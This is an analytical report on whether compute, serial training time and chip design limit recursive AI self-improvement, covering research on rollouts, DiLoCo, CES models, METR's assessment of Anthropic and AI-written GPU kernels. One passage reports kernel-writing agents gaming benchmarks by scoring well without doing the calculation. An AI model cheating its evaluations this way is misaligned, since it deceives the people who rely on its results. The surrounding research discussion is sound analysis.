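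For an AI to improve quickly, short training runs would matter more than large ones, and the limits on training compute fall with the square of the time allowed. If a run lasts one week instead of three months, efficiency drops at about 10²⁶ FLOP according to the formula, which is less than Grok 4 used. With a batch of 25 million tokens, that threshold rises to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of Grok 4's size could then finish in a week, but it would take about two million H100s.

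### Reinforcement learning has to wait for the model to write

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers improve models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Unlike in pretraining, the model has to write the training text itself, one token at a time, so the speed limit of a single copy also limits training.

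*DORA* (2026) reports that writing the attempts takes 50% to 80% of the time for each training step. Much of that time goes to a few very long attempts. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that the longest attempt in a batch is typically 25 to 32 times as long as the median one, and *Seer* (2025) found that finishing the last long attempts can take almost half of the writing time. Most of the chips have little to do while these attempts finish. *Part II* (2025), a paper about a training system called ROLL Flash, points out that extra GPUs barely reduce this delay, although they do speed up the calculation of the updates.

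An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 21 minutes at the earlier speed of 78 tokens per second, so 1,000 updates that each wait for one such attempt take 15 days. At the 981 tokens per second that Kimi K2.6 reached on Cerebras's wafers, they would take 28 hours. Fast chips therefore speed up this kind of training as well as thinking, as long as they can load new weights after every update, which Taalas's chip cannot do. On tasks that use other software, the attempts also have to wait for that software to run.

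Developers can avoid some of the waiting. RollPacker sets aside problems that lead to long answers and handles them together in a few long rounds. Speculative decoding speeds up each attempt without changing what the model learns from. The most radical option is asynchronous training, in which the chips keep updating the weights while long attempts are still running. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek now uses it for nearly all its reinforcement learning. Once the system has enough finished attempts for an update, it interrupts the rest, and the model later continues them with the new weights.

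The drawback is that some of the training text comes from an older version of the model. *DARTS* (2026) warns that this can make training unstable and the final model worse, and *Seer* notes that many developers therefore prefer to wait for all attempts to finish. According to *Laminar* (2025), allowing attempts to be only one update old is not enough to hide the delay from the longest ones. Asynchronous training keeps the chips busy, but the model still cannot learn from the outcome of a long attempt until that attempt ends.

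### Training at several sites with slow links

Developers can also relax the requirement that all chips have the same weights after every update. In ordinary training, the chips combine their gradients at every update. For a model with 12 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, this means exchanging at least 24 gigabytes, which takes 38 seconds over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. Training across distant data centres over such a link would be extremely slow.

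A method called DiLoCo, described in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), avoids most of this communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of updates. The sites then average their changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to a shared model. All the copies continue from that model. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the sites send the changes in small parts while training continues, and compress each number to four bits. This version achieved similar quality to ordinary training with 400 times less bandwidth.

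The next version also lets sites continue without waiting for slow or broken ones. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also simulated a system of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. The system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue with fewer chips after a failure. Both methods produced models of about the same quality.

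In another test, the team quadrupled the number of chips for half of the computation. This cut the training time by 38%, almost exactly what perfect division of the work would give, while ordinary training became only 20% faster. But the model had only 2 billion parameters, and the largest in these experiments had 12 billion, far fewer than leading models have. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites evidence that the method works better as models grow, so it may also suit larger ones.

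DiLoCo helps more with the bandwidth limit than with the latency limit. It makes slow links between sites much less of a problem, but each copy of the model still has to do its updates in order, and each update still has to pass through every layer. Dividing the text among more copies also works much like using a larger batch, so adding copies probably stops helping at some point.

### Improving a model without starting again

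An AI may be able to improve by fine-tuning itself instead of training a successor from scratch. Fine-tuning continues the training of existing weights on a smaller set of examples. In the worked example, 1,000 further updates on 5,000 H100s would take about two hours. Better prompts and tools need no weight updates, so an AI could write and test them in minutes or hours. If such changes were enough to sustain improvement, the length of a pretraining run would hardly limit how fast the AI improved.

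Even a new training method does not always require a new training run. When Merrill and colleagues changed the batch size of a partly trained model, they needed 2 billion of a planned 600 billion tokens to see whether its performance recovered. An AI could test some improvements to its own training this way and keep the weights it already had.

It is less clear how much an AI could improve this way. Prompts and tools help a model use abilities it already has, and a short round of fine-tuning may not teach it very different ones. Companies spend heavily on longer training after the first stage, which suggests that they can't get the same results in a few hours. *Laminar* reports that xAI used 200,000 GPUs for one reinforcement learning job. A new network design usually needs new weights, although distillation can transfer much of an older model's ability to the new model.

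An AI could therefore go through many quick rounds of improvement while a larger model trained. If those rounds all relied on the same pretrained weights, their gains might soon shrink, and the AI would then have to wait for the larger model. With enough chips, training a model of GPT-4's size could take days instead of months, but a company that always trained the largest model it could afford would still wait months.

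## Whether self-improvement would wait for computing power

An AI that improves itself in quick rounds, without waiting for a new training run, still needs chips for experiments. Researchers usually try a new training method on a small model first, because they cannot tell from theory alone whether it will work. If a company has too few chips to run all the experiments, millions of AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results.

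### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems that do research find better algorithms, training data or ways to use a finished model. Better algorithms do the same work with less computation, so the same chips can run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which then look for further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and its manufacturer TSMC, so each new chip does more. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build the factories and run them, so the number of chips grows.

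Only the software loop can run on a fixed stock of chips. It also has the shortest delays. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to automate it first because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it. The table gives their rough odds that progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the work, leaving aside regulation and conflict.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Odds that this loop alone accelerates | Odds together with the loops above it |
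|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | All labour in chip factories and their supply chains | 80% | 90% |

The odds for software depend mainly on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. It measures how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the research that goes into it. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many researchers find the same improvement in half the time. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of researchers, but the next doubling is harder to find:

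time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2 and one doubling takes six months, the next takes 5.3 months. After ten doublings, the next takes less than two months. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next takes almost three years.

Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The calculation assumes that nothing else holds the researchers up, but Chan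 and colleagues say a shortage of chips for experiments might.

### A ceiling on the pace of research

Sceptics of a software explosion argue that AI researchers, however clever, have to run experiments to learn what works. At first they could get more out of each chip by designing better experiments. Once they had made those improvements, further progress would need more experiments. Because ideas get harder to find, each new idea would take more experiments than the last, so progress would slow down on a fixed stock of chips.

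Economists have a formula for this kind of dependence, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the same research group as the three loops, applies it to AI research:

pace of progress = (α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute stands for the chips available for research, and labour for the thinking that people and AIs put into it. Compute, labour and the pace all equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and Forethought puts it at 0.5. The substitution parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the lower ρ is, the less one can make up for a shortage of the other.

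When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, adding labour can raise the pace only up to a ceiling. For example, a ρ of −0.4 roughly matches an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI has used to argue against a software explosion. If compute stays at 1, its term stays at 0.5. If labour rises to 1,000 times today's level, its term shrinks from 0.5 to 0.03, because 1,000^−0.4 is 0.063. The two terms add up to 0.53, and raising this to the power of 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives a pace of 4.9. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and the pace reaches its ceiling of 0.5^−2.5, or 5.7.

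| Research labour compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. More labour then always helps, but a hundredfold increase brings only a tenfold gain. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

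### Why the ceiling could be high

Forethought expects ρ to be closer to zero in AI research than in manufacturing. The published estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would multiply labour by thousands or millions. Most also measure effects within about a year. Estimates over longer periods are higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whatever resources are plentiful. That takes people years or decades, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

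The estimates also cover only the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers to guess how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was a factor of six. The survey is small and the answers are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, better human researchers alone would speed up research by more than the ceiling of 5.7.

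Forethought also argues that researchers need chips to run experiments, and that an algorithm twice as efficient lets the same chips train twice as many models of a given ability. Research labour and the number of experiments would therefore both grow during a software explosion. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms do not provide more of those. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is evidence against a strict limit, although progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

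Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, need almost no experiments. An AI trying to improve quickly could focus on the work that needs the fewest chips. Forethought mentions, as an extreme case, AIs that work out an experiment's arithmetic in their own reasoning, though it considers this infeasible. This would be extremely inefficient on current hardware. Kimi K2.6 performs about 64 billion operations to write one token, so working out a single multiplication in words would take billions of times more arithmetic than having the chip do it directly.

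Forethought's final argument infers ρ from the ceiling. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, Forethought finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The helpers could stop failing experiments early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. Forethought therefore thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. The argument rests on intuition, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

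Forethought argues that within that range, compute would make little difference early in an explosion. This seems somewhat too optimistic, because in the table, research with 1,000 times today's labour advances only a third as fast at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0. Forethought itself gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a software explosion large enough to raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

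### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing power and staff can substitute for each other in AI research. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and the price of computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to that change by using a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute.

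They express the result as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is related to the parameter above by ρ = 1 − 1/σ. There is no ceiling if σ is above 1, which makes ρ positive, but there is one if σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. By this measure, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips quite easily.

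The second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. A single operation became cheaper over the decade, but leading models grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The result is σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would not speed up progress unless the number of large experiments also grew.

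The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they estimated some of the wages from job postings and similar sources. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they used one news report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

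In their model, if σ is above 1, a software explosion needs only an *r* above 1. If σ is exactly 1 (ρ = 0), *r* multiplied by labour's share of the research effort has to exceed 1, so with equal shares for labour and compute, *r* would have to be above 2. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are below 2, if those estimates describe the return on labour and compute together. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each proportional improvement in algorithms to make the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

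The strict conditions apply only if better algorithms do not give researchers more useful experiments. The disagreement therefore depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. The earlier measurements of critical batch size illustrate both points, since two teams agreed on a growth rule but a third could not say whether its results fitted it.

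Later economic models have not resolved the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves bottlenecks in computing power for experiments and training to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the chips used for running AI researchers, for experiments and for training as separate inputs, any of which could become scarce.

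When the stock of chips is fixed, AI researchers and experiments compete for them. Suppose ρ = 0, labour and experiments matter equally, and a company divides its research chips between the two. Progress is fastest when each gets half. If the company gave 90% to the AI researchers, it would have almost twice as many of them, but progress would be 40% slower. Speeding up each researcher makes the competition worse, because a copy running at top speed uses many chips that could have run experiments.

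### Experiments that have to happen in order

At ρ = 0, a million times more labour would make research 1,000 times faster, so a year of progress would take about nine hours. But the large training run calculated earlier would take at least 33 hours in practice. The CES formula allows such results because it includes the amounts of labour and compute but not the order in which steps have to happen.

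In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, criticises the standard growth models for assuming that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed, even though the models allow for diminishing returns. He gives the example of a project to make a robot factory more productive. However many of today's engineers join the project, productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

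He divides the problem for AI research into two parts. The first is that experiments contain steps that must run in order, so only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. In an earlier example, 1,000 training updates took about two hours. Forty tests of that length, each designed using the previous result, would take more than three days, even with a million researchers who needed no time to think. This is Amdahl's law applied to a research programme, with the tests as the serial part.

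Researchers could not avoid the wait by trying every possibility at the same time, because there are far too many. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion weights of one bit each has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

The second part is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find. Because copies of an AI can share what they know far more easily than people can, Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines take over research. But copies also tend to have the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

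Trammell calls the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example, and an accurate simulator that let the robot factory test many changes at the same time would be another. In his model, the scarcer of research effort and this technology limits progress. Improving the technology is itself a research problem, and what happens after full automation depends on how fast the technology improves.

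If computing power keeps up with the growth in research effort, progress explodes, as the usual models predict. If it lags behind research effort but still improves faster than technology as a whole, progress also explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, and progress then continues at that rate.

Trammell thinks automated research will probably still lead to a technological explosion, and his model does not cover every way AI could speed up research. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent and choose better experiments, which would shorten a series of tests by removing the unnecessary ones. Developers might also train AIs to differ from one another more than people do. Davidson and colleagues are more confident of an explosion, but they also limit its pace, to a theoretical maximum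 of about 100 times the recent speed, with effective training compute doubling every day or so.

Trammell proposes testing how much research can run in parallel by giving AI agents a fixed period of time to work on a well-defined problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Experimenters would repeat the test with larger and larger groups, note the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way, and see whether better coordination tools raise it. The fixed period matters because ideas also get harder to find over time, which could be mistaken for a limit on parallel work. His underlying paper also suggests checking whether past improvements to NanoGPT were independent of one another or could only have come in sequence.

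In July 2026, Trammell reported no results from such a test and wrote that the question had barely been studied. People and AI agents already compete publicly to train NanoGPT in the shortest time, but their records cannot replace the test because the competition does not vary the number of agents.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic, a company in the early stages of the software loop, now provides some evidence. By its own measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Between August and October, staff of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining whether this had sped up progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed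 about 15 of its employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Lorica adds that it is unclear how far the result applies to work without clear right answers.

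METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot check its analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part most relevant to whether chips limit research. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover this analysis.

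Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its previous rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, as at ρ = 0, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase now needed at perhaps ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

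If these figures are right, AI researchers already wait for computing power to a considerable extent, since roughly ten times the labour produces only two to three times the progress in algorithms. But the figures give little indication of where the ceiling is. In the earlier table, ten times the labour gives a pace of 2.4, 2.8 or 3.2, depending on ρ, and METR's estimate is far too uncertain to distinguish between these. The columns diverge clearly only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating the acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. But a low ceiling would stop the acceleration long before then, and current data would look almost the same whether the ceiling was low or high.

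Anthropic's experience also differs from the pure software loop because its stock of chips was not fixed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that chips for experiments could still explain a lot of it. A company whose researchers become several times more productive has a strong reason to give them several times more chips to test their additional ideas. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of their combined effect, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%.

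Tadepalli assumes, without measurements, that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion, because a sensible company would. This could explain why METR might find no bottleneck. A company that can buy more chips, or take them from other uses, may be able to run enough experiments even if a fixed supply of chips would quickly limit the same researchers.

AI companies publish little that would settle the matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three things the company now measures for the public, including how it divides its computing power. Such figures can show whether research compute grew along with AI labour, but not how much faster research would go with more compute. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments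 and running AI researchers, and to provide evidence on whether compute or long training runs slow progress.

Tadepalli concludes that the importance of research compute is a reason to restrict it through regulation. How well a restriction would work depends on ρ. At ρ = 0, halving a company's research compute would slow its progress by 29%, and the company could make up the loss by doubling its AI labour. At ρ = −0.4, with AI labour already at 1,000 times today's level, the same cut would reduce the pace of progress from 4.9 to 2.5 times today's, and adding more AI labour could not raise it above 2.8 times.

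## Whether an AI could redesign its way past the hardware

An AI with a fixed stock of chips could write software that gets more work out of each one, or it could design better chips. AI systems already do some of both. They can rewrite the software for a chip in days, but a new chip usually takes years to go from the first plans to a working data centre, and only part of that time is spent thinking.

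### Kernels written by AI

A kernel is the program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. A fast kernel keeps data in on-chip memory and keeps as many of the chip's circuits busy as possible, so a kernel that suits one chip may run poorly on the next. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, matrix multiplication became twice as fast, but the circuits for exponentials, which attention also needs, improved less. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that FlashAttention-4, an attention kernel for these chips, avoids the slow circuits by approximating exponentials with multiplications and additions. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert teams need months to write such a kernel for each generation of GPUs.

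AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, automates this work. Language models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made a matrix multiplication kernel for the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for only about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5% and found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average.

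Several teams reported larger projects in 2026. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave an AI agent seven days to improve an attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200, and it tried more than 500 ideas without human help. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote a megakernel, which runs a model's whole forward pass as a single task. Qu, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, ran over a thousand agents at once on 235 problems from an NVIDIA benchmark. Oliaro and colleagues built KernelSeek, an agent that a person steers with short questions.

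The table shows how the results depend on the comparison. PyTorch is a widely used software library for AI, and cuDNN is NVIDIA's collection of kernels.

| System | Reported | Compared with | Speed of the new kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Google's kernel for Gemini | 1.23 times |
| AVO | March 2026 | cuDNN | up to 1.035 times |
| AVO | March 2026 | FlashAttention-4 | up to 1.105 times |
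| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Optimised PyTorch code | 18.7 times |
| KernelSeek | November 2026 | FlashAttention-3 | 1.16 times on average |
| KernelSeek | November 2026 | FlashAttention-4 | 1.46 times on average |
| CompoundingKernel | November 2026 | Optimised PyTorch code | 4.4 times on average |

The largest gains are over general-purpose code. AI usually made much smaller improvements to kernels that experts had already spent months on. KernelSeek's 1.46 is an average over many kinds of workload. On workloads taken from real models, it beat FlashAttention-4 by only 10%, which is close to AVO's best result.

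### How much faster could kernels get?

NVIDIA's benchmark includes an estimate of how fast a perfect kernel would run at the limits of the B200. For single operations, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the PyTorch code. Qu and colleagues' kernels were 4.0 times as fast, so further work could speed them up by a factor of 2.5 at most. The remaining factor is 2.8 for groups of operations that run together. It is about 4 for low-precision operations, because a perfect kernel would be 38 times as fast as the baseline and theirs were 9.2 times as fast.

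An AI could therefore gain a lot from better kernels, but it could not keep doubling their speed for long. The search also had diminishing returns, with the agents making 73% to 85% of their progress in the first 15% of the running time. But the limit applies only to a given operation on a given chip. FlashAttention first became fast by avoiding unnecessary memory reads and writes, and an AI might find a model design that needs fewer or faster operations.

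For a company, the cost of the whole service matters more than the speed of one kernel. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels OpenAI uses to serve its models. These and other kernel improvements cut serving costs by 20%, so the same money buys 25% more output. The model also ran hundreds of experiments to improve its own speculative decoding, which made token generation over 15% more efficient. An AI that does research on the same chips could use savings like these to run more copies of itself.

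An AI can't do these searches by thinking alone, because it has to run each kernel on a real chip to find out how fast it is. Qu and colleagues conclude that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited their search. One repair to their system let it test 3.6 times as many kernels per hour. The tests also have to catch cheating, since an agent may find a way to get a good score without doing the calculation. The benchmark's designers rejected 14.5% of the submissions in their own agent runs for cheating of this kind.

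The evidence on whether AI still needs human help is mixed. Oliaro and colleagues first built an autonomous agent with many specialised tools, but after 133 steps its kernel was still only half as fast as FlashAttention-3. With human help, KernelSeek overtook FlashAttention-3 on the same task. People sent 162 messages over the whole project, mostly a sentence or two long, asking, for example, whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (July 2026) also found that kernels made with human help beat those from fully autonomous agents. But AVO ran for a week without people. At Amazon, agents wrote all the kernels and chose what to try next, while people approved repairs to the system, divided the computing power among problems and decided which kernels to submit. People also added a few notes, including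 design suggestions, to the instructions for some problems. In KernelSeek, people mainly questioned the agent's conclusions, which another AI could probably learn to do.

Kernels that run on several GPUs matter most for the serial speed of a large model, because its chips spend so much time exchanging data. AI was weaker at writing these. Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tested models on 87 such problems in June. The best model solved fewer than a third, although a few of the generated kernels were faster than any publicly available ones. Newer models may do better.

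### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers knew how to train neural networks with several layers by the 1980s, but these networks became dominant only after 2012, when one trained on GPUs won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Companies had developed GPUs for video games. Transformers later replaced recurrent networks partly because they suit GPUs better. There may therefore already be a superior design that looks bad only because it runs slowly on today's chips.

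Two commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disagree about what this means for an AI that improves itself. One argues that an AI restricted to one family of chips might find no meaningful improvement, however intelligent it was. He gives the example of the brain, where most possible connections between neurons do not exist. A GPU saves little time by skipping missing connections unless they follow a regular pattern. He guesses that a chip built for irregular patterns could run such networks 100 times faster with the same amount of silicon. He also expects AI to go through five to ten design changes that each require new hardware, as computer graphics did.

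The other commenter replies that fitting software to existing chips already makes sense for people, and would make even more sense for an AI that could do software research much faster. An existing chip can run an enormous number of different programs, and some achieve the same savings in a different way. For example, a program can sometimes replace a large matrix with two narrow ones whose product is nearly the same. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has 16.8 million entries, while two matrices of 4,096 by 256 have 2.1 million in total. The chip then reads and multiplies an eighth as much, and it needs no special circuits for irregular gaps. The loss of accuracy depends on the matrix.

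The results on kernels support the second view for operations that people already use. After working for a week on one kind of attention, AVO took only 30 more minutes to adapt the kernel to the kind in which several attention heads share a record of the text. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that writes kernels for several makes of chip, including Meta's own. These kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch code. Such systems would allow a fairer test of ideas that fail today because nobody has written good software for them.

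Software cannot add missing circuits to a chip, though. Nobody knows whether the best design for an AI would run, say, 100 times more slowly on GPUs than on a chip built for it. If it did, an AI could test small versions of the design but would not have enough computing power to train a large one. It would then know which chip was needed but would have to wait for someone to build it.

### From a plan to a working data centre

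Companies rarely publish full schedules for their chips, so the figures below are rough. They describe a leading AI chip made with the newest technology.

| Stage | Usual time | What faster thinking could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 to 2 years | Most of it |
| Simulation and verification | 1 to 2 years, mostly alongside design | Much of it, but simulations need computing time |
| Manufacture and packaging | 4 to 6 months | Very little |
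| Testing and correcting the first chips | 3 to 12 months | Finding the faults, but not making the chips again |
| Installation | A few months, or 1 to 3 years with a new building | Planning, but not construction |

Companies release new chips more often than these times suggest because they develop several generations at once. Taalas needs only two months for a hardwired chip, presumably because most of the circuit stays the same from one model to the next.

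Chips are slow to make because a factory builds each circuit in layers, through a thousand or more steps, and must finish each layer before starting the next. A second factory would double the number of chips but would not deliver the first one any sooner. Moving an urgent batch to the front of every queue saves some time but does not shorten the heating, coating and etching.

Suppose design and verification take 24 months, and manufacture, testing and installation take another 12. If an AI did the design and verification instantly, a new chip would be in use after 12 months instead of 36, or three times as fast. The AI might also save time later by making fewer mistakes, because engineers who find a serious fault in the first chips have to correct the design and send it through the factory again, which can take months.

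AI is now regularly used in chip design. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It rewrote the circuit in Verilog, a chip design language, and engineers included the change in an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still gave correct results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for TPU design. One odd-looking circuit surprised the engineers, but it was efficient enough for them to build into the next generation of TPUs. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for choosing which data to drop from a full cache, a job that had previously taken people months.

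AI can also help with manufacturing. The chip company Substrate used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography several times faster. Lithography is the process that prints circuits onto silicon with light, and engineers can use the faster program to simulate larger parts of a chip. These examples show better circuits and faster individual tasks. They don't show that the whole process from plan to data centre got shorter, because Google DeepMind does not say how much sooner any chip was ready as a result.

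### Does simulation hold chip designers back?

People argued about whether computing power limited progress in computing long before AI could design circuits. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from 2018 that they could use but not study, or making them work with computers from 1998. At the time, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months, a trend known as Moore's law. He guessed that the better computers would shorten this to perhaps 17 months and the worse ones would lengthen it to 19, because Intel's progress depended mostly on its people and factories.

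Jed Harris, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in the division that develops manufacturing processes, disagreed in the comments. He said more computing power led to faster progress, probably almost in proportion. The slowest signal path in a chip limits its clock rate, and engineers need realistic simulations to find such paths and test their corrections. Better simulations also let them leave smaller safety margins. Design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, which he thought was possible only because the computers used to design them had improved too.

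Harris estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He expected the company to use much of this speed to try more radical designs. But he assumed that developing new manufacturing processes would not speed up at all, because much of that work is physical experiments. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily chip designers depended on simulating the physics of their chips.

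Even if Harris was right, an AI could still speed up chip design considerably. Suppose each year of progress requires a month of simulation on the best computers of the day. An AI that did all the human work instantly would still have to wait for that month, so progress could be at most 12 times as fast. This limit would hold in every generation if chips grew more complex as fast as computers improved.

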